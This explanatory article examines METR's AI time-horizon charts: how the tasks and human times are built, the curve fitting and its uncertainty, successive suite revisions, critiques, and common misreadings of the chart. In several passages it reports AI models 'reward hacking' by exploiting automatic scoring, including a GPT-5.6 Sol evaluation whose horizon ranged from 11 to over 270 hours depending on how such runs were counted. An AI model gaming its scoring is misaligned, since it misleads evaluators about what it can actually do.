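# How AI capability charts are over-read, and how researchers and companies react to jumps in them

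## What do the best-known AI capability charts measure?

A capability chart plots AI models by release date and by a score for what they can do. Companies and research groups publish many of these charts. Newcomers are most likely to have seen the one from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. Each dot on METR's chart is a model, with its release date on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis shows a length of time, from seconds at the bottom to many hours at the top, and the dots climb from left to right in nearly a straight line.

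People well outside the field now treat that line as a gauge of AI progress in general. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest score on it. The reporter partly endorses the joke that the chart is holding up the global stock market. One of the chart's main authors complained in a note on METR's website that many readers overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. Judging that complaint requires knowing what the vertical axis shows.

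### How METR builds a time horizon

Ordinary AI tests become saturated, meaning that after a few generations of models, the best ones answer nearly all the questions and the test no longer separates a good model from a better one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody has written a test with some questions easy enough for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph, and others hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model that writes complex programs in one go.

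Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, avoided this by combining several sets of tasks and measuring every task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter.

The paper uses 170 tasks, nearly all related to software. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from one minute to thirty hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. Another, which takes just under an hour, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples.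 The remaining seven, from a collection called RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems, each with a fixed rating of eight hours. A program can score every task automatically, which keeps the measurement cheap and consistent but excludes work whose quality only a person could judge.

METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they could. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Failed attempts are excluded, and on the two collections of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 tasks with no usable timing, the researchers used their own estimates.

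These people were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. A "one-hour task" on the chart is therefore one that would take a capable newcomer an hour, such as a freelancer on their first day. Someone who knew the project might need only a few minutes.

METR then runs the model inside a harness, software that gives it tools such as a command line and returns the results to it. The model gets several tries at each task (eight in the paper, six in METR's later practice), and each try counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a graded score, the researchers set the pass mark at the level that human experts reached. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current figures, the whole process takes one to two weeks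 per model, partly because staff have to look for "reward hacks", runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task.

All this leaves a long list of passes and fails, each attached to a human time. Models nearly always pass the very short tasks and mostly fail the very long ones, so the natural summary is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near zero as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve:

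P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b is the slope. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t equals h, the bracket is zero and P comes out at one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Every time the task gets half as long, the bracket grows by one, and the logarithm of the odds of success grows by b. A large b makes a cliff: the model does almost everything below its horizon and almost nothing above. A small b makes a gentle slope. For each model, the fitting procedure looks for the pair of values that best matches the record of passes and fails. (Kwa and colleagues write the formula without specifying base 2, but the base changes only the units of b.)

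As the last step before plotting, METR computes a confidence interval, the range of values that the data and the method leave plausible. It does this by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new random samples from its own data. In each of 10,000 rounds, METR draws task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks, and recomputes the horizon from that sample. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that METR added to the chart in December 2025, the horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and the interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

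### What a "five-hour" model does with a one-hour task

A model with a 50% horizon of nearly five hours cannot be trusted with every task up to five hours long. The December 2025 figures for Opus 4.5, on the original suite, were a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those two points are enough to determine the formula's curve, which has two parameters.

An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 289 minutes to 27 minutes takes 3.42 halvings, so each halving adds 1.39 / 3.42 to the log-odds, which makes b about 0.4. The success rate at any other task length can be calculated the same way. For example, a one-hour task is 2.27 halvings below the horizon, which gives log-odds of about 0.92 and a success rate of about 71%.

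| Human time for the task | Success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The "five-hour" model fails nearly three in ten of the one-hour tasks but completes a third of the tasks that take a person two working days. Its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, without a sharp drop at five hours.

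These percentages illustrate the fitted curve and are not a tally of Opus 4.5's results on one-hour tasks. As the note on METR's website points out, a curve with two parameters cannot bend separately at its two ends. A model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when it improves on the hardest tasks, even if it has got no worse at the easy ones. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons among the models they tested. For Opus 4.5 the factor is almost eleven. The larger gap may reflect how the model performs, or it may be partly a result of the curve's limited flexibility.

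A model with a 71% success rate on one-hour tasks may still pass some of them every time and fail others every time. METR gives a breakdown for GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 passed about a third of these tasks on every try, failed about a third on every try, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives such a model a familiar kind of task may find it far more dependable than they would expect from the headline figure, or hopeless, and they can't predict which from the horizon alone.

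### The log scale and the doubling time

METR plots each model's horizon against the model's release date. The vertical axis is a log scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two minutes is as tall as the step from one hour to two hours. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor in every period, so it looks like a straight line on this axis.

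The choice of axis strongly affects how the chart looks. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the milestones: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4; 40 minutes for o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model; 3 hours for GPT-5; and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. On an ordinary axis 18 centimetres tall, with 12 hours at the top, GPT-5 would sit at 4.5 centimetres, o1 at 1 centimetre and GPT-4 at 1 millimetre, while GPT-3.5 would be indistinguishable from zero. The chart would seem to show almost no progress for years and then a very steep rise. On a log axis, the same five models climb at a fairly even pace, with GPT-4 three doublings above GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6 two doublings above GPT-5. Both charts are accurate, but the log version makes a change of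 pace easier to spot, because it appears as a bend, and the absolute size of the latest gains easier to miss.

The slope of the straight line gives the number that people quote most, the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the release date and found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Comparing just two models gives a similar figure. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 included in a revised version of the paper, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly twelve doublings, in a little over six years. Kwa and colleagues most wanted to estimate the doubling time, and they are more confident in it than in the horizon of any single model.

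The straight line assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by replacing the logistic curve's fixed relation between human time and difficulty with a flexible one fitted to the data. The relation was close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour was hardly more difficult for the models than one that takes two minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute horizon with a fairly small improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much larger one, even though the two steps are the same height on the chart. The early models crossed that flat stretch around 2023 and 2024, so some of the steepness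 in that part of the line may come from using human time to measure difficulty. Fithian re-estimates the horizons rather than rejecting them, and his values predict held-out results better. He suggests that readers look at the diagnostic plots alongside the horizons, especially when someone adds longer tasks.

### Three versions of the suite

METR has since added longer tasks twice. The first version, from March 2025, is the 170-task suite that Kwa and colleagues used to estimate that the horizon doubles every seven months. They already saw hints of faster growth, because o3 was well above the long-run trend and a fit to only the 2024 models gave a doubling time of 143 days.

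By the end of 2025, the suite had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the strongest models. Most of the tasks used in the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so few could test a model whose horizon was already several hours. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), usually shortened to TH1.1, introduced a larger suite and new testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that already had estimates. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, so changing the tasks did not overturn the earlier results. The estimated time horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for models released since 2024.

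This explains why press coverage of the chart can give a different doubling time from the paper. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, while the 2025 paper gives seven. Both figures are real, but they cover different years. The seven-month figure covers all the models back to 2019, and the four-month figure matches only the recent ones.

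TH1.1 soon had problems too. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements. In May, it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable on the current tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced the third version, TH2, on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. TH2 includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite. It also includes more open-ended work, some of which calls for judgment, where the models did much worse. Across TH1.1 and TH2 together, the doubling time is about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. That is a little slower than January's estimate of 89 days, but the two figures rest on different tasks and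 on horizons from before and after the March correction, so the difference does not establish a slowdown.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, lists GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, among the models that can finish tasks of about one human work week. That figure is rounded and second-hand, so it deserves caution. Another reason for caution with horizons this long is that Newsroom America describes the added tasks as ones "estimated" to take people far longer. Estimates are hard to avoid because each timing of a week-long task costs at least a week of a professional's pay, and about half of the attempts on the longer tasks in the original suite failed.

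### Percentage scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Most capability charts are much simpler than METR's. They plot the share of questions a model gets right on one fixed test. A typical test is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. According to figures collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023, Claude 3 Opus scored 47% in February 2024, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025. These scores are easy to understand, and calculating them doesn't require timing humans or fitting a curve.

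The test measures poorly at both ends of its scale. The questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, and the test can't distinguish between very weak models. No model can score above 100%, so a line that climbs from 35% to 87% in two years has to flatten soon afterwards, however much the models improve. Readers could easily mistake this for a slowdown in AI. A high score also doesn't show that a model is good at other work. Second Thoughts notes that by 2018 language models were beating people on a test of reading comprehension while remaining useless for most tasks.

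Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, tried to build a long-run measure from tests like these. Any one test separates models only while their scores are in the middle of its range, and models pass through the middle quickly. But tests can be linked through models that have taken more than one. If a dozen models have scores on both an easy test and a hard one, those scores show how much harder the second is. A model with a score only on the hard test can then be placed on the same scale as an old model with a score only on the easy one. The statistical procedure does this for many tests at once. Each model gets a single capability number, and each test gets a difficulty and a steepness. These are linked by the same kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses, and the values are chosen to come as close as possible to reproducing all the scores. The capability number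 is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.

METR's time horizon bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people, while the ECI bases a test's difficulty on how badly models do on it. Using model scores makes the ECI cheaper to extend, because Epoch doesn't have to pay people for week-long timings. But it also leaves the index without a natural unit, so a gap of two points does not translate into hours or dollars.

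A single number also hides differences between subjects. Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic rival, 164. When he computed the index from mathematics tests alone, Astra scored a record 170. On software engineering tests, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164, so a programmer who chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker model for the job. The index also leaves out anything its tests don't cover. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried the successors of these two models and four other models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI.

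## How much does one new point on the chart tell us?

The slope of the line through all the dots on METR's chart is far more reliable than the position of any one new dot. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and o3 in 2025, the time horizon doubled nearly twelve times. If METR had overestimated o3's horizon by a factor of two, the true count would be nearly eleven doublings, and the doubling time would be about 9% longer. The same error would be serious for someone who wants to know what o3 itself can do, because its true horizon would be 55 minutes of human work instead of 110.

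An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the slope. If METR's human testers had all worked at half the proper speed, every horizon on the chart would be twice as long as it should be, which on a log scale would move the whole line up without making it steeper. In a January note (METR, 2026), Thomas Kwa, the 2025 paper's first author, applied similar reasoning to GPT-2, the oldest model, arguing that it makes little difference to the trend whether its horizon was half a second or three seconds. Kwa also saw little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

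### Was Claude Opus 4.5 above the trend?

The point for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, looked like a leap. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and METR estimated its time horizon at 137 minutes on the original suite. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November, 109 days later, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes, more than double GPT-5's.

The old trend, one doubling every 207 days, already predicts some of that rise. In 109 days the horizon should grow by a factor of 2^(109/207), or about 1.44, from 137 minutes to about 197. The measured value is 47% higher, but its confidence interval runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. That range includes 197, so the result is compatible with no change of pace.

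The estimate for Opus 4.5 is also compatible with very different rates of progress. If GPT-5's value were exactly right, the bottom of Opus 4.5's interval would mean that the horizon had fallen slightly, and the top would mean that it was doubling every five weeks. Kwa wrote in the January note that he had no idea whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

When METR re-estimated both models on the larger TH1.1 suite, GPT-5 came out at 214 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320. Extrapolating from GPT-5's new estimate with a seven-month doubling time predicts 308 minutes for Opus 4.5, so almost all of the apparent leap disappears. This comparison of two neighbouring models doesn't establish that the seven-month trend held, because METR's fit to all the models since 2024 on the same suite gave a doubling time of 89 days, which would have predicted about 500 minutes for Opus 4.5.

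Starting from GPT-5 is a simplification, because any error in GPT-5's own value carries over into the prediction. Kwa puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, which would turn the prediction of 197 minutes into a range of roughly 100 to 400. Starting from o3 instead gives much the same prediction. When GPT-5 came out, o3 stood at 92 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. OpenAI had released o3 on 16 April, and 222 days of growth at the old rate gives 193 minutes. A proper test would compare Opus 4.5 with a line fitted to all the earlier models and allow for the uncertainty in that line.

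### Too few long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.5 is three and a half doublings wide, or two years of progress at the old pace. Most of that width comes from a shortage of long tasks. The original suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, and for much of 2025 the best models had horizons in that range, so a few results could move a model's horizon a long way. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, but METR's curve still put its horizon at 59 minutes because it failed all of the few tasks between two and four hours.

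Running the same tasks more often helps little. Fithian and his co-author, Drew Nguyen, looked at how often a model either passed every try at a task or failed every try. A curve like METR's, assuming independent tries, predicts this for about 60% of model-task pairs, but it happened for 83%. Eight tries at one task therefore give much less information than one try at each of eight tasks.

The shortage matters most at the top of the chart. The tasks a model passes give a lower bound on its horizon, and those it fails give an upper bound. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so little was left to set the upper bound. Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours around its 12-hour horizon, and quotes David Rein of METR calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

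In a March 2026 post for METR, Alexander Barry showed that the 12-hour figure depended on only a few tasks. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but about 15% are public, including all five of the RE-Bench research problems in TH1.1. Barry recalculated every model's horizon using only the private tasks. Most moved by 5 to 10%, but the horizon for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the RE-Bench problems were excluded. Opus 4.6 had succeeded every time on one of those problems, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores looked legitimate because Opus 4.6 is generally good at this kind of optimisation problem. Its measured horizon would have been much lower if the suite had included fewer such problems.

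The obvious remedy is to add tasks. For TH1.1, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The change also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. A trend fitted to two years of models is less certain than one fitted to six, and it depends far more on the long tasks.

### Human times that nobody measured

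METR's confidence intervals account for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but they don't account for error in the human time assigned to each task, which is often only an informed guess. Fithian and Nguyen found that 29% of the TH1.1 tasks use an expert's estimate because METR had no usable timing. The share is much higher among the longest tasks. In the discussion under Jonas Moss's reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had timings from people who had finished them.

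Barry compared estimates with timings on tasks that had both. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the time people took. Single timings were not much better, with 80% within a factor of three of the task's typical time.

Errors like these do not simply cancel out. Suppose that ten tasks each really take six hours and the estimates scatter widely around that figure. The tasks that appear at the top of the list, at fifteen or twenty hours, will be the ones with the worst overestimates. A model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. Barry tried two ways to gauge the effect:

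- He capped every task at eight hours, which cut the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.
- He added extra noise to the human times on purpose, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated backwards to a case with no noise. This suggested cutting the best models' horizons by about 30%, though he could not rule out any cut from zero to 60%.

Kwa replies that errors in the human times barely affect the long-run slope, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the overestimates grew steadily from nothing on the shortest tasks to a factor of two on the longest, there would be about 12 real doublings instead of 13, and the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one.

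In the same note, Kwa reports that his colleague Tom Cunningham pointed out a weakness in this defence. The unmeasured times are concentrated among the long tasks, so they mainly affect the recent models, and an error there could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025. The arithmetic supports him. The horizon rose from 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, which is a little over four doublings in 14 months, or one every 3.4 months. If the Opus 4.6 horizon were twice the true value, there would be a little over three doublings, or one every 4.4 months.

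At the end of November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertainty in the human task times affects the horizons and doubling times. It replaced each fixed human time with a range of plausible values, to allow for how few people had tried the task, for failed attempts, and for tasks that no one had finished. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

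The horizons were much less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%. A shared bias in the human times had a bigger effect. If the testers as a group differed from the typical professional as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long raised horizons by 28 to 47%. METR leaves those failures out because, according to Kwa, people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, though he agrees that including them would lengthen the measured times. This correction moves the horizons in the opposite direction from Barry's, so we can't assume that METR's horizons are all too long.

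The check is a blog post by ErnestScribbler, who says that AI wrote practically all of the code, so it warrants caution. ErnestScribbler also admits that he or she could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because METR has not published the necessary data. If it did, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one.

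### The choice of curve

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted S-shaped curves to models' passes and fails. The fitting program penalized steep slopes, a technique called regularization, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its horizon. A shallow curve that matches its high success rates on those tasks reaches 50% at a longer task length, which overstates the horizon. Removing the penalty cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and changed the older ones less.

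Barry then examined how much the choice of curve matters once the mistake is corrected. In one experiment, he changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record is strictly better than the real one, yet the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so it can fit a few failures there only by becoming shallower. This raises the predicted success rate on long tasks, which is how the model's failures on short tasks had lengthened its horizon.

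He then fitted about a dozen other curves. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most gave lower 50% horizons than METR's, but still within METR's wide interval. The curve that best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit used a single slope for all the models, which suggests that METR's separate slopes reflect a good deal of noise.

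The 80% horizon is the less certain number. Analyses of the same METR data gave different values for it, as an exchange between Moss and METR showed. Moss argued that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, and that hard ones lower average success more than easy ones raise it. For the newest model in his data, which Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for a task picked at random and about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length. METR's figure was 42 minutes. Kwa replied that METR's curve already reflects the spread in difficulty because it is fitted to all the tasks of a given length, and Moss withdrew his claim that METR had measured only typical tasks. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had mistaken noise in the estimated human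 times for real differences in difficulty.

Moss and METR were much closer on the pace of growth. Moss found a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a plausible range of 3.7 to 5.1, close to METR's estimate for recent models. He could not tell whether that pace was increasing, because steady exponential growth, two kinds of faster growth and a curve that eventually levels off all fitted the existing points about equally well.

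### Runs in which the model cheated

When METR's staff find a reward hack, they have to decide how to score the run. Passing it would credit the model with work it didn't do, but failing it may be too harsh, since the model might have been able to complete the task without the hack.

How METR treated cheating mattered more than any of the statistical choices above when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, in June 2026. Depending on that treatment, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than sixteen months of progress at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues later estimated. The two higher values also depend on extending the curve far beyond anything the model attempted, because no task in the TH1.1 suite is longer than 30 hours.

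### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise the care that went into METR's tasks and technical report. But they reject the premise of the chart's vertical axis, that the time a task takes a person shows how difficult it is. They mock one prediction based on the chart with the example of picking out the r's in "strawberry", which a child can do in seconds but language models notoriously got wrong.

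Evidence from outside METR's suite gives the objection some support. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should be a fair guide to the hours a job takes. Kwa lists this result among the limitations of the time horizon and says he still doesn't know the reason for it. Fithian and Nguyen also cite METR's own finding of only a weak link between the time a task takes humans and AI success on questions about videos, and the same finding by Mertens and colleagues (2026) across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

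METR could have avoided the assumption by using item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, in which a question's difficulty is estimated from who gets it right. Kwa and colleagues considered and rejected this, partly because a model's score would then depend on which other models had taken the test. They also wanted a result in units that people understand.

Fithian and Nguyen's study, published in October 2026, supplies what METR left out. For each pairing of a task and an AI system, they modelled the chance of success, p, as

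log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·d

where a is the system's ability, d is the task's difficulty and b is a slope common to all the systems. They estimated each difficulty from the systems' results, with human time as a guide: d is a smooth function of the logarithm of human time, plus one adjustment for the family the task belongs to and another for the task itself. METR's method amounts to assuming that the function is a straight line and that the adjustments are zero. To compare the two approaches, they fitted each to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the remaining fifth, rotating through all five parts. The new model did better on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

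Across METR's suite as a whole, the time a task takes humans was a good predictor of its difficulty, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty changed little with human time. Horizon estimates changed substantially for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new values fell outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly identical.

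The researchers then plotted ability alone, without converting it back into human time. After they stretched and shifted this ability scale to match METR's, the two sets of values were almost identical, with a correlation (R²) of 0.996. This considerably weakens the objection for METR's own tasks, because a critic who rejects the hours on the vertical axis still gets a chart of nearly the same shape. The fitting does not use release dates, so it could not have created the upward trend, which Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute.

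They assume that METR's tasks resemble real work, but their method cannot show whether this is true. They also warn that the relation between time and difficulty could flatten again, or become steep, on tasks longer than those they studied. TH2's tasks are far longer and extend into that range.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the units. It applied METR's method to Project Euler, a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems, along with a second method that assumes a different relation between human time and success. The two methods ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The horizons depended on the family of tasks and the human times used, so a two-hour horizon in that study need not mean the same as a two-hour horizon on METR's chart.

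### Who the human testers were

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticises how METR measured the time people take to complete tasks. METR recruited 140 testers for the HCAST tasks, mainly through its employees' professional networks, and used 286 successful attempts across 97 tasks, or about three per task. Witkin argues that no one can generalise from such a small and biased sample to software engineers at large, let alone to people in general. He adds that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

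The complaint about pay is weaker than it sounds because of the bonuses Witkin describes. If a tester earned $100 an hour and a task took people four hours on average, finishing it successfully earned a bonus of half the hourly rate for each of those four hours, or $200. Finishing faster than everyone else earned the full rate for those hours, another $400. Taking an extra hour earned $100 but put the $400 at risk, so only a tester with no hope of coming first had a clear reason to go slowly.

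He is right that the sample is small and unrepresentative, and METR concedes much of this. Kwa writes in his note that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster than METR's testers, and that different conventions for handling human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 suggests that the effect could be larger. This matters to anyone who reads a five-hour horizon as five hours of an average programmer's work. Kwa's defence is that METR applies the same human times to every model, so testers who are too fast or too slow change the height of the line far more than its slope.

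Witkin also suspects that some of the answers were in the models' training data. He matched the task families in the 2025 paper with METR's contamination ratings and concluded that around a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions. Unlike a slow group of testers, this could make the trend line steeper, since newer models may have absorbed more of the public material. When Barry recalculated the horizons using only private tasks, most 50% horizons hardly changed, which would be unlikely if memorisation were widespread, although the 80% horizons of many recent models fell.

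Defenders of the chart often reply that other benchmarks show similar exponential trends. Witkin answered in a comment at Transformer, which published his article, that many of those benchmarks rely on guessed human times, that their tasks are unrealistic in much the same ways, and that the leading AI companies train their models hard for all of them. Agreement among benchmarks that share these faults is weaker confirmation than it looks. But guessed times and unrealistic tasks would be present in a benchmark every year, so they could not cause the upward trend. Training aimed at the kinds of task that benchmarks contain could cause it. The models would then really be getting better at those tasks, but not necessarily as fast at anything else.

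## What do readers take from the time-horizon chart that it does not say?

A reader can account for every error bar on METR's time-horizon chart and still misunderstand what the vertical axis means. Thomas Kwa devotes much of his January note for METR to mistakes of this kind, which can matter more than the statistical uncertainty. An error bar of a factor of two is small compared with the differences between kinds of work, which can reach a factor of 100.

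### How long a model can work alone

The hours on the time-horizon chart's axis are hours of human work, so they don't show how long a model can run. Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*, a chapter of an online book, nevertheless presents the horizon as the time a model can "keep working on its own." Kwa points out that when models succeed, they are usually much faster than people. A model might finish a five-hour task in a few minutes, or run all weekend on a ten-minute task and get it wrong.

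Companies measure running time separately. OpenAI counts it in "agent workdays", each of which is eight hours of continuous work by an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the daily figure per researcher rose from 0.5 agent workdays to 5.7. It rose partly because researchers run several agents at once, and by mid-October more than two thirds of them had at least four running simultaneously. Starting more agents raises this number even if no agent can do a longer task than before.

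### Software and everything else

Faisal's headline begins "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work" and goes on to say that AI still fails "the Judgment Test", but many readers will remember only the first half. METR's tasks come mostly from software and AI research, so a week on the chart means a week of that kind of work. Claude Mythos Preview reached 16 hours on the chart in May 2026, which alarmed many people online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that the chart did not show Mythos doing most of what people can do in 16 hours. His example was watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly.

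In follow-up work, METR applied the same method to other fields. It found fairly similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which a model operates programs by looking at the screen. Kwa attributes this partly to poor perception. At that ratio, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to seven and a half minutes in visual computer use. Kwa also puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), the post that announced the chart, warned that models could not reliably handle fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance.

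A gap of 40 to 100 times is between five and seven doublings. If computer use improved at the original pace of one doubling every seven months, it would be three to four years behind software, which is not out of reach. But we can't tell from the size of the gap whether it will improve at that pace.

One reason to expect software to be ahead is that AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. This works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that tasks with harder-to-check answers may not have sped up as much. METR's automatically scored suite is also biased toward tasks that are easy to check. Kwa points out that any task a program can grade is also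 one a company can train on, so a benchmark of such tasks will tend to overestimate real-world performance.

### Whether to hand over a task below the horizon

A model can be unreliable even on tasks far shorter than its time horizon, as Opus 4.5's 71% success rate on one-hour tasks shows. A manager who declines to hand over a one-hour task may therefore have understood the chart correctly. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a Faster, Please! newsletter article about the Mythos result, instead treats companies' reluctance as a matter of trust. It implies that a model with a 16-hour horizon can do the work and that managers have yet to catch up.

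Kwa says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to 98% gives a task length of about 22 seconds, but nobody should take that figure seriously. Kwa says that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

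The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything in METR's task suite. Marcus replied that plenty of room remained if METR required 80% or 95% success instead of 50%. An 80% horizon is further from the suite's ceiling, but a stricter threshold also makes the result depend more on a few failures, some of which may be caused by flawed tasks.

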